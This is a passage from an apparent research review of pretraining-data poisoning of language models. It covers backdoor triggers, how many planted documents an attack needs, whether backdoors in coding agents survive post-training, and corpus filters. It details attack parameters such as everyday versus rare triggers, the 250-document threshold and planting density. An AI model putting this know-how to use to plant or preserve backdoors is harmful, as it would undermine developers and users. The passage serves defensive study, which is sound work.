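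Newer rewriting tools may keep even more claims, because they are designed to stay close to the source. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriter with a reward for faithfulness, and reports that it removes page clutter while keeping the essence of the text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that extracts the text of each page and then keeps, trims, deletes or rewrites it. The rewriting instructions are to preserve every factual detail. The model does not reword pages that it keeps or only trims, so an odd string in one of them could survive too.

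Rewriting can also bring back pages that the filters would have dropped. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), 81.7% of the rewritten documents that the researchers selected came from low-quality pages that would normally have been excluded. None of these three projects was designed to test planted text, but a developer who adds rewriting to a pipeline should measure inclusion again, because the 5.5% figure for filtering no longer applies.

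### Lowering the odds at each step

HalfLife multiplies its three numbers, so halving any one of them halves the result. Graf and colleagues suggest a fix for each number but did not test any of the fixes.

*Comment-aware extraction* would bring the share of comments that survive extraction below 71.9%. A developer could remove comments before filtering, or filter them separately from the article. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura includes comments by default but can leave them out, according to its *Python usage* guide. Because websites mark up comments in many different ways, anyone who uses either program should count how many get through with the setting on and off.

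On forums and question-and-answer sites, the comments are the main content, so removing comments everywhere would discard much of the web's informal explanation and argument. Labelling each part of a page would let developers choose more finely what to keep. *AICC* (2025) shows that this is practical on a large scale. A small model sorted every block of a page into main content or clutter to produce a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, though comments had no separate label. Yu and colleagues do distinguish comments when they grade extraction, but they treat reader comments under an article as optional, so an extractor gets the same score whether or not it keeps them. Penalising extractors that keep these comments would give developers a reason to choose ones that leave them out.

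Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, which would lower the share that survives filtering. In the appendix's count, about 23% of pages with a comment system accepted such posts. However, down-weighting these pages also reduces the weight of the article above the comments, even if nobody has tampered with it, and it doesn't stop people who are willing to register. Accepting posts without an account is therefore a better reason to check a page more closely than to drop it.

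Comparing crawls over time would flag pages where new comments have appeared since the last visit. But about 36% of the addresses in the December 2025 crawl were new to Common Crawl, so they had no earlier copy to compare. Whole pages also change constantly. In Common Crawl's statistics, which run to late 2024, the overlap in identical content between monthly archives is about the same size as the estimate's 1% error, partly because the archives cover different pages. A developer would therefore have to compare the comments themselves, and new comments are normal in any active discussion.

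Comparing crawls may be more useful as a way to impose a waiting period, like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed for wiki snapshots. A developer could accept a comment only if a later crawl still finds it, which gives moderators time to remove it. But many websites, unlike Wikipedia, have nobody who checks old comments, so a comment can survive for a year on an abandoned blog without anyone reviewing it.

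Site owners can reduce the number of pages where attackers can plant text by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. WordPress, the publishing software, ran on 85.2% of the pages with comment systems counted in the appendix, so a change to its default settings could reach a large part of the web at once. Site owners already have a reason to act because spam annoys their readers. But moderators remove comments that bother people, so they may leave up a false claim that is polite and plausible.

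## Judging how much planted text is enough

A 0.13% chance of inclusion is reassuring only if a model needs a lot of planted text before its behaviour changes. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried, regardless of what percentage of the training data the documents made up. Researchers used to express the necessary amount as a percentage, which made large models look hard to poison because they train on more text. In pretraining, the evidence that so few documents are enough still covers only simple behaviours.

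### Why large models looked safer

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% planted text. Three of their four planted behaviours were still measurable after post-training. The simplest behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger, also lasted when only 0.001% of the data was planted.

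If an attacker needs to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, the amount of planted text must grow with the corpus. Researchers often train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as *Chinchilla-optimal*. At that ratio, a model with 20 times the parameters gets 20 times the data, so an attacker who needs 0.1% of it must plant 20 times as much text. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

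The 2024 experiments could not test this reasoning because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A fixed percentage was therefore also a fixed amount, so 0.1% was always 100 million planted tokens. The 0.001% that was enough to produce gibberish was about a million tokens, only 2.4 times what Souly and colleagues later needed.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

To tell the two explanations apart, Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, to see whether the amount of clean text alone made a difference. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models trained on 6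 to 260 billion tokens each.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. This is harmless in itself, and the team could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse may comply even without the trigger.

The team measured success by *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the average token about a 1% chance. Each model continued 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the trigger and once without, and the team compared the perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed at any size. These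 increases measure how badly the output degraded on average, not how often the trigger worked.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that is 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token corpus. The table compares this with what the older 0.1% assumption would require.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
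|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The figure of 250 is the middle of three values that the team tested, and they did not look for the exact minimum. Anthropic's charts of the same runs suggest that the minimum is somewhat lower. In most cases the gibberish appeared after a model had seen between 100 and 250 planted documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500 of them. The number also varied slightly between models. With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to show the effect and ended with an increase of about 240, compared with more than 400 for the others.

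Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, results stayed similar when the amount of clean data varied fourfold. Another plausible reason is that a rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so the model sees no examples of normal behavior after it. If so, a false claim about a well-covered subject should need more planted text, since many clean pages contradict it, but the experiments with the 72 models did not test this.

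For someone defending a corpus, the number of planted documents that remain is a stricter standard than the percentage removed. A filter that removes 99% of 25,000 planted documents still leaves 250 in the corpus.

### A second behaviour, and how the planted text was spread

The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To avoid full training runs, they resumed training a published 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia series from its halfway point. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the added data. Here the team could report an attack success rate, the share of triggered outputs in which the model changed language. Runs with very different percentages reached similar success rates once the models had trained on the same number of planted examples.

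A model trains on *batches*, groups of examples that it processes together before each update of its weights. Souly and colleagues put planted examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and this spacing made little difference to the number needed for the attack to work. Density within a batch mattered more, and the model needed more planted examples in total when they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text, and crowded batches provide fewer updates for the same number of examples. They expect density to matter little in a real attack, where planted documents would rarely share a batch.

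Another test used batches made up entirely of planted text, starting at three points in pretraining, the last of them almost at the end. The backdoor worked well after about four batches at all three points, regardless of how much clean training came before. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so the model had seen about 4,100 planted ones, far more than 250. Packing them so densely probably wasted many of them. Even so, the required number can stay steady as clean data grows and still differ widely between behaviours and training methods.

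### Planted examples in fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted an equation to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

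Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The team warns that many other equations would fit the same results, so the slow growth in β is more reliable than the exact figures.

They found much the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor. The attack needed 50 to 90 planted examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Changing the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update, had a bigger effect than adding clean data. The number of planted examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as the team cut the rate to a sixteenth.

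In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that success depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded. They trained agents to take a hidden action, and assumed the attacker was the model's publisher, who controls all of the fine-tuning.

Extra clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In one set of experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on planted examples never learned to reply in German, as intended. When the researchers mixed in clean examples written by the original model, the highest rate of German replies in each run was between 88% and 98%. When they used general instruction data instead, the rate stayed at zero. The result depends on a particular kind of clean data, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary web text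 strengthens backdoors, but it is evidence against treating dilution as a defence.

### What later clean training removes

Clean text weakened the backdoor when it came after the planted text, but had little effect when mixed in with it. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the language switch worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training lowered the rate by about the same amount. Backdoors that started equally strong weakened at different speeds, depending on the spacing and density of the planted text. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them.

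Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it. A short period of clean training largely stopped this while the real trigger continued to work, so testers were less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning on clean data went further. When all the planted examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

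Developers cannot count on pretraining to end with a long stretch of clean text. If 250 planted documents sit at random positions in a corpus, the last one comes, on average, 99.6% of the way through (250/251). A midtraining stage with clean data could provide that stretch, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe midtraining's effect on planted behaviour as unknown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Post-training is a separate test because it teaches new behaviour as well as adding clean text.

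### Whether larger models learn planted behaviour more easily

The near-constant count makes sense if larger models learn more from each planted example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by fine-tuning 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same sets of 5,000 examples. Of these examples, 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) taught the models to answer harmful requests, express a political bias or write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

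After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful answering and the political bias. They also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but that trend was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 series, the larger models seemed less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from *distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code trend is significant in four of the five passes, but this support is weaker because the team excluded Gemma 2 only after seeing that it went against the trend.

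An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), had mixed results on whether larger models are more affected by planted text. In one experiment, 100 planted examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that in the other experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

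Every dataset Bowen and colleagues used had 5,000 examples, so their results cannot show whether the count or the percentage of planted examples matters. Their lowest share, 0.5%, is also about 3,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Their results do give fairly good evidence that larger models tend to learn more from the same planted data, which is half of the explanation for why the count needed stays constant.

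### More harmful behaviour

Anthropic cautions that the 250-document result may not hold for more complex behaviours. Hu and colleagues tested one such behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent that operates a computer run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on corpora with planted text, then used clean post-training to turn them into these agents.

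With 250 planted documents, the success rate was 0% at all three sizes. With 2,500, it ranged from 0% to 1.4%, even though the team counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Each result came from a single run, and the results do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any post-training. The agents may never have learned the backdoor, or post-training may have removed it. Either way, the experiment does not support applying the 250 figure to a finished agent.

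Larger amounts did work. When planted text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the success rate with the more effective trigger was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. These results are consistent with Bowen and colleagues' finding on model size, but because all three models had the same corpus, they don't show whether the number of planted documents or their percentage of the corpus matters. Runs with a different trigger and 50,000 documents per model might have shown this, but the success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest model to largest, were too noisy.

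The percentage still matters for damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training time. Under such a law, 250 documents do less general harm as the corpus grows. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to plant a large share of its data, unlike one who wants a single response to a single trigger.

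### Whether a rare trigger limits the harm

A backdoor is less of a concern in a chatbot that reads only its user's messages than in a system that also reads web pages. The chatbot's backdoor has no effect unless the user types the trigger, and an attacker who types it spoils only their own conversation. But if a system reads web pages, a stranger can put the trigger on one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a publisher might use a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, putting the trigger in its articles to stop AI systems from drawing on them.

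A trigger can also be ordinary text. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string with text that users at a particular company might naturally include in their requests. In their largest model, the ordinary trigger worked within 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the rare one on 10.5%. On a single attempt, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%. The ordinary trigger also worked in forms absent from the planted documents. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary trigger came in requests to set something up, where the planted action fits more naturally, while the rare one came with unrelated tasks.

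Some planted behaviour needs no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues made models' answers favour one product over another or repeat a factual mistake whenever a user asked about the subject, and the effect persisted after post-training.

These replies show that a rare trigger does not reliably limit harm, but they depend on far more planted text than 250 documents. The ordinary trigger reached 92.7% with about 500,000 documents. It failed in the finished agent at all three model sizes with 250 documents, and at both sizes Hu and colleagues tried with 2,500. The planted beliefs made up 0.1% of the corpus.

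### Applying the count to a real corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas most attempts to plant text through the open web would fail. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was already the attacker's main difficulty, so knowing exactly how many documents an attack needs helps defenders more than attackers. But that number also determines how much access an attacker needs. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability of 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents included, and about 119 million to get the 155,000 documents that the 0.1% assumption requires for a 13-billion-parameter model. Planting text on 119 million pages would be much harder to hide than planting it on 190,000.

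The range of corpus sizes tested is another limit. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 23 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. The number of planted documents needed changed little across their corpora, which spanned a factor of 43, so it is plausible but untested that the result extends to 5.9 trillion tokens. They also varied the amount of data only between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on all of Olmo 3's data would see about 450 tokens per parameter, and they did not test whether 250 documents would still be enough at that ratio.

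## Checking whether planted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues used 250 planted documents to make models write gibberish, but they tested those models at the end of pretraining. People mostly use models that have also been through post-training, and the evidence on how post-training affects planted behaviour is mixed. In one 2026 experiment, a planted action survived every stage of post-training and appeared more often in larger models. In another, a planted preference mostly faded, and faded more in larger models. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would explain the difference.

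### Why later training might erase it

Post-training changes the same weights that store what a model learned in pretraining. Neural networks can lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the biggest losses in culture and general knowledge.

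Later training might erase a planted false claim as it does some facts, but most facts survive. The larger models also forgot less, which suggests that planted claims would last longer in them. This is weak evidence, since Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models forgot more. They also point out that a model that answers a question wrongly after training may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it in reply to that question.

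Backdoors may be harder to remove than facts. Clean post-training data will almost never contain a rare trigger, so it will rarely correct the planted response directly. The training could still accidentally weaken the backdoor by changing weights it depends on, or teach the model a general habit of refusing that also covers the planted behaviour.

### How a study tests this

Post-training usually has two or three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on example conversations with good answers. In *preference training*, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely. The studies described here used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this stage. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results.

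To test whether a behaviour survives, researchers plant text in a pretraining corpus, train a model on it, apply post-training with clean data only, and measure the behaviour after every stage. They also train an unpoisoned model in the same way, so that they don't mistake ordinary behaviour for an effect of the planted text. For example, one of Graf and colleagues' small models preferred the planted brand 60.6% of the time after fine-tuning, but the unpoisoned model of the same size preferred it 55.1% of the time. The planted text accounted for only about 5.5 percentage points.

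Researchers must also test a suspected backdoor by giving the poisoned model prompts without the trigger. If the behaviour appears there too, the model has learned a general habit rather than a backdoor.

### Backdoors inserted after pretraining

In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning a model from Anthropic's Claude family, then gave it standard safety training. One planted behaviour was writing insecure code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

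Zhang, Rando and colleagues object that the attack in *Sleeper Agents* required a whole fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only edit web pages has no access to that stage. The paper is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't establish that text from the web can create a lasting one.

In later experiments of this type, clean training removed much more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters whose backdoors worked on every test prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. The rates show no trend with model size. Each comes from 100 prompts, each tried once, so a difference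 of one percentage point is a single prompt. An attacker who can keep trying could still use a backdoor that works 7% of the time.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training (DPO) on clean data completely deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Before that training, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in a model with 1.7 billion parameters when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were planted. Afterward, a separate scoring model rated the answers about the same with or without the trigger.

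### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to follow planted text from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They tested four kinds of behaviour separately, planting each in 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
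| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did when asked with a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | No | Answers shifted towards the planted choice |

The team called an effect persistent if they could still measure it against an unpoisoned model. This is a low standard, since an effect can lose most of its strength and still meet it.

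The failure with harmful requests is weak evidence about whether post-training would remove this backdoor from a more capable model. Souly and colleagues cite it as a backdoor that mostly did not persist, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues report that their models could not reliably produce harmful answers even before safety training. The trigger did change the output, often into incoherent text, and the team suspects that the models had not trained long enough to learn such a complex behaviour.

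The team reduced the amount of planted text only for the gibberish backdoor. That backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% of the data as at 0.1%, but it no longer clearly persisted at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-repetition experiments, but its tests came before safety tuning, so they don't show whether the backdoors survive it.

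Larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor. The team saw no clear link between model size and vulnerability for the other behaviours, and suggested this might be because the models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for a full model of this kind.

Souly and colleagues also ran a small test, with a less worrying result. They took models with the backdoor that switches from English to German and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. In the Pythia model, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

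However, that training targeted the behaviour the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know what is in the corpus cannot target the correction as well. The team considers the evidence on persistence inconclusive and says it did not test realistic post-training.

### An agent built from a poisoned corpus

Hu and colleagues studied a more realistic and more harmful case in October 2026. They built *command-line agents*, which carry out a user's requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The agents had a backdoor meant to make them run an attacker's command. In the main experiment, planted text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus at all three model sizes.

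All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line tasks. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with results that software could check. The team trained each combination three times with different *seeds*, the starting numbers that determine random choices such as data order.

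The agents received about 1,000 test prompts for each of the two triggers: everyday text from a particular company and a rare string. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model took the planted action as training progressed, measured as the share of prompts on which it did so at least once in 32 attempts.

| After this stage | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
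| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The planted action became much more common after clean fine-tuning. With the everyday trigger, its rate across the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% straight after pretraining and from 87.9% to 96.7% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent works. Once it learns the format during fine-tuning, the behaviour it learned earlier can appear. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore be falsely reassured.

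The controls are good evidence that the planted text caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the action, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

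The kind of planted document also mattered. These figures come from the more effective of two kinds. With the other kind, also at 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model's final rates were 3.2% with the everyday trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. A failed attempt to plant a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that post-training would generally remove it.

### One success in 32 attempts

The 92.7% figure counts any success in 32 attempts, so it is not the chance that an agent runs the planted command when it meets the trigger once. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because the agent may meet a trigger many times across many users' work, and the attacker needs only one success.

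If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

1 − (1 − p)^32

With *p* at 1.8%, the single-attempt rate for the rare trigger in the largest model, this gives about 44%, but the measured rate was only 10.5%. The successes were therefore concentrated on some prompts (and in some training runs), where the agent produced the command repeatedly, while on most prompts it never did. Such averages can hide cases where the backdoor is fairly reliable.

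The next table gives both measures for all three sizes after the last stage of training. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the three runs.

| Model and trigger | At least once in 32 attempts | Range across runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, everyday | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, everyday | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion, everyday | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
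| 0.6 billion, rare | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion, rare | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion, rare | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers and both measures. With the everyday trigger, every run of the largest model scored higher than every run of the middle one. The trend for the rare trigger is much less certain, because the ranges overlap and there are only three runs of each size.

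### Results with less planted text

The rare trigger almost stopped working in the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained with less planted text. It succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 planted documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. On a single attempt, the rates were 0.04% and 0.07%.

These rates are low but probably not zero. The 1.4% is about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the same agent never produced the command on those tasks when the trigger was absent. But the team did only one run for each amount, and it attributes the slightly higher result with fewer documents to chance.

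The drop from 0.1% may also look steeper than it is, because the team compared the single runs with the best of three 0.1% runs. That run reached 20.0%, while the three averaged 10.5% and the worst reached 3.8%.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model that reached 20.8% with 50,000 planted documents did not fit the trend with model size. It also did better than all three models of its own size with about ten times as many planted documents. Its corpus was smaller, at 40 billion tokens, but its planted share of 0.025% was still only a quarter of theirs. Differences between individual runs can evidently be large enough to hide the effect of model size or the number of planted documents.

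Nobody has tested the everyday trigger at document counts between 2,500, which failed in the two smaller models, and roughly 500,000, which worked.

### Brand preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, a behaviour that needs no trigger. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the data. They then used supervised fine-tuning on clean safety and chat examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

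The team took pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability, rather than asking it for a recommendation. The table shows how much planting 0.1% of the data increased preference for the planted company, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
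|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text shifted all five models by about the same amount. The larger models lost more of that shift during fine-tuning. The team used the same test before and after, so they could directly measure how much of the shift survived.

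The remaining effects in the two largest models are too small to measure well. Each score is based on 60 test questions, 20 for each of three pairs of companies, so 2.6 points corresponds to fewer than two questions. But both models still scored slightly higher than their unpoisoned counterparts at all three planting rates. The team also tried two other formats for the planted text. With one of them, the largest model ended 0.3 points below its unpoisoned counterpart, effectively no difference.

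The amount of planted text mattered less after fine-tuning than before it. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planting text in 0.001% of the data left an effect of 2.3 points, almost the same as the 2.6 points left by planting it in 0.1%.

### Why the results on model size differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
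|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Preferences for products, among others | Preferences for companies | Running a command after a trigger |
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning and DPO | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Measure | Which of two answers is likelier | Which of two answers is likelier | Whether the agent writes the command |
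| In larger models | No clear pattern for preferences | Less of the effect remains | The action is more common |

Neither the use of 32 attempts nor the quantity of planted text explains the disagreement. Hu and colleagues found the same rise with model size on a single attempt. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data, so the largest received about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest, yet it kept less of the effect. In the agent experiment, every model received the same amount of planted text.

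A trigger could help planted behaviour survive. Ordinary fine-tuning contains many questions and recommendations that might weaken a general preference, but it could leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears in the training data. Triggers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues also planted preferences, and theirs were still measurable in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues even reused three of the same company pairs. The two teams used different planted documents and post-training data, and nobody has tested which of these made the difference.

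Larger models may also be better at learning or carrying out the planted action without being better at retaining it through post-training. Bowen and colleagues had already found that larger models tend to learn more from the same planted examples. Writing a working command in response to a new request also takes more skill than rating one sentence as more likely than another. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their data cannot distinguish this from better learning. The behaviour was hard to observe before fine-tuning, so there is no reliable baseline for calculating how much of it survived.

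Both trends could also be correct, but for different ranges of model size. Planted behaviour might fade more as models grow towards a billion parameters, then fade less as they grow beyond that. The preference experiments stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, and only the smallest of the three agents was below that size, so the two studies barely overlap in the model sizes they cover.

An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by planting a preference and a triggered action in the same set of models, giving them all the same post-training, and measuring both behaviours at every stage. No published study has done this. In the meantime, the fading of brand preferences is not a good reason to expect post-training to remove triggered actions from an agent. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run.

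Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers of the largest models plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining runs, at several rates, and check whether the backdoors survive in the finished model. The developers would know each trigger, so they would not have to find a hidden one first. The test would also cover model sizes and post-training methods that outside researchers cannot afford to reproduce.

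## Searching a corpus and a model for planted behaviour

To find a backdoor that someone else planted, developers have to search the corpus before training or the model afterwards. Corpus filters work well when developers know specifically what to look for, but they work poorly on planted text that resembles the text around it. Some tools can find a backdoor in a model, but researchers have tested them on backdoors inserted after pretraining, not on ones that a model learned from its pretraining corpus.

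### How filters look for planted text

A *signature filter* searches for a pattern already linked to an attack, such as a particular string. It takes little compute and rarely flags harmless text, but it misses new patterns. An *anomaly filter* looks for statistically unusual text, for example text with a high perplexity or with some words far more common than in a similar dataset. In *model judgement*, a language model reads each document and rates how suspicious it is. This can pick up meaning as well as wording, but it takes much more compute per document, and somebody has to specify what counts as suspicious.

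Filters work well against conventional attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two on a fine-tuning dataset whose planted examples all contained the same odd word. A word-frequency filter caught every planted example and flagged no clean ones. A model judge also caught them all but flagged 6% of the clean examples, which had no trigger but were objectionable in other ways. Knowing how an attack works also helps. When the team gave a judge a full description of a covert code, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

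### False alarms when planted text is rare

Suppose that 250 of a corpus's billion documents are planted, and that a filter catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare:

planted documents caught = 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248, leaving two or three

harmless documents flagged = 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

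false alarms per real find = 1,000,000 / 248 ≈ 4,000

Someone who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about eight working years to read them all, and would find a planted one about every 67 hours. To produce only one false alarm per real find, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in four million.

A second filter helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same rates, it would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep about 245 of the planted documents, which leaves about four false alarms for each planted document found. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a harmless document that looks odd to one filter often looks odd to another.

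A developer can also delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This removes only 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three planted documents, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. False alarms therefore interfere more with finding out whether anyone attacked the corpus than with cleaning it. The exception is when the flagged text is concentrated in a subject the model needs, such as computer security.

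The 99% figure is doubtful because a developer can measure it only on known planted text, and an attacker's text may look different.

### Planted text that filters miss

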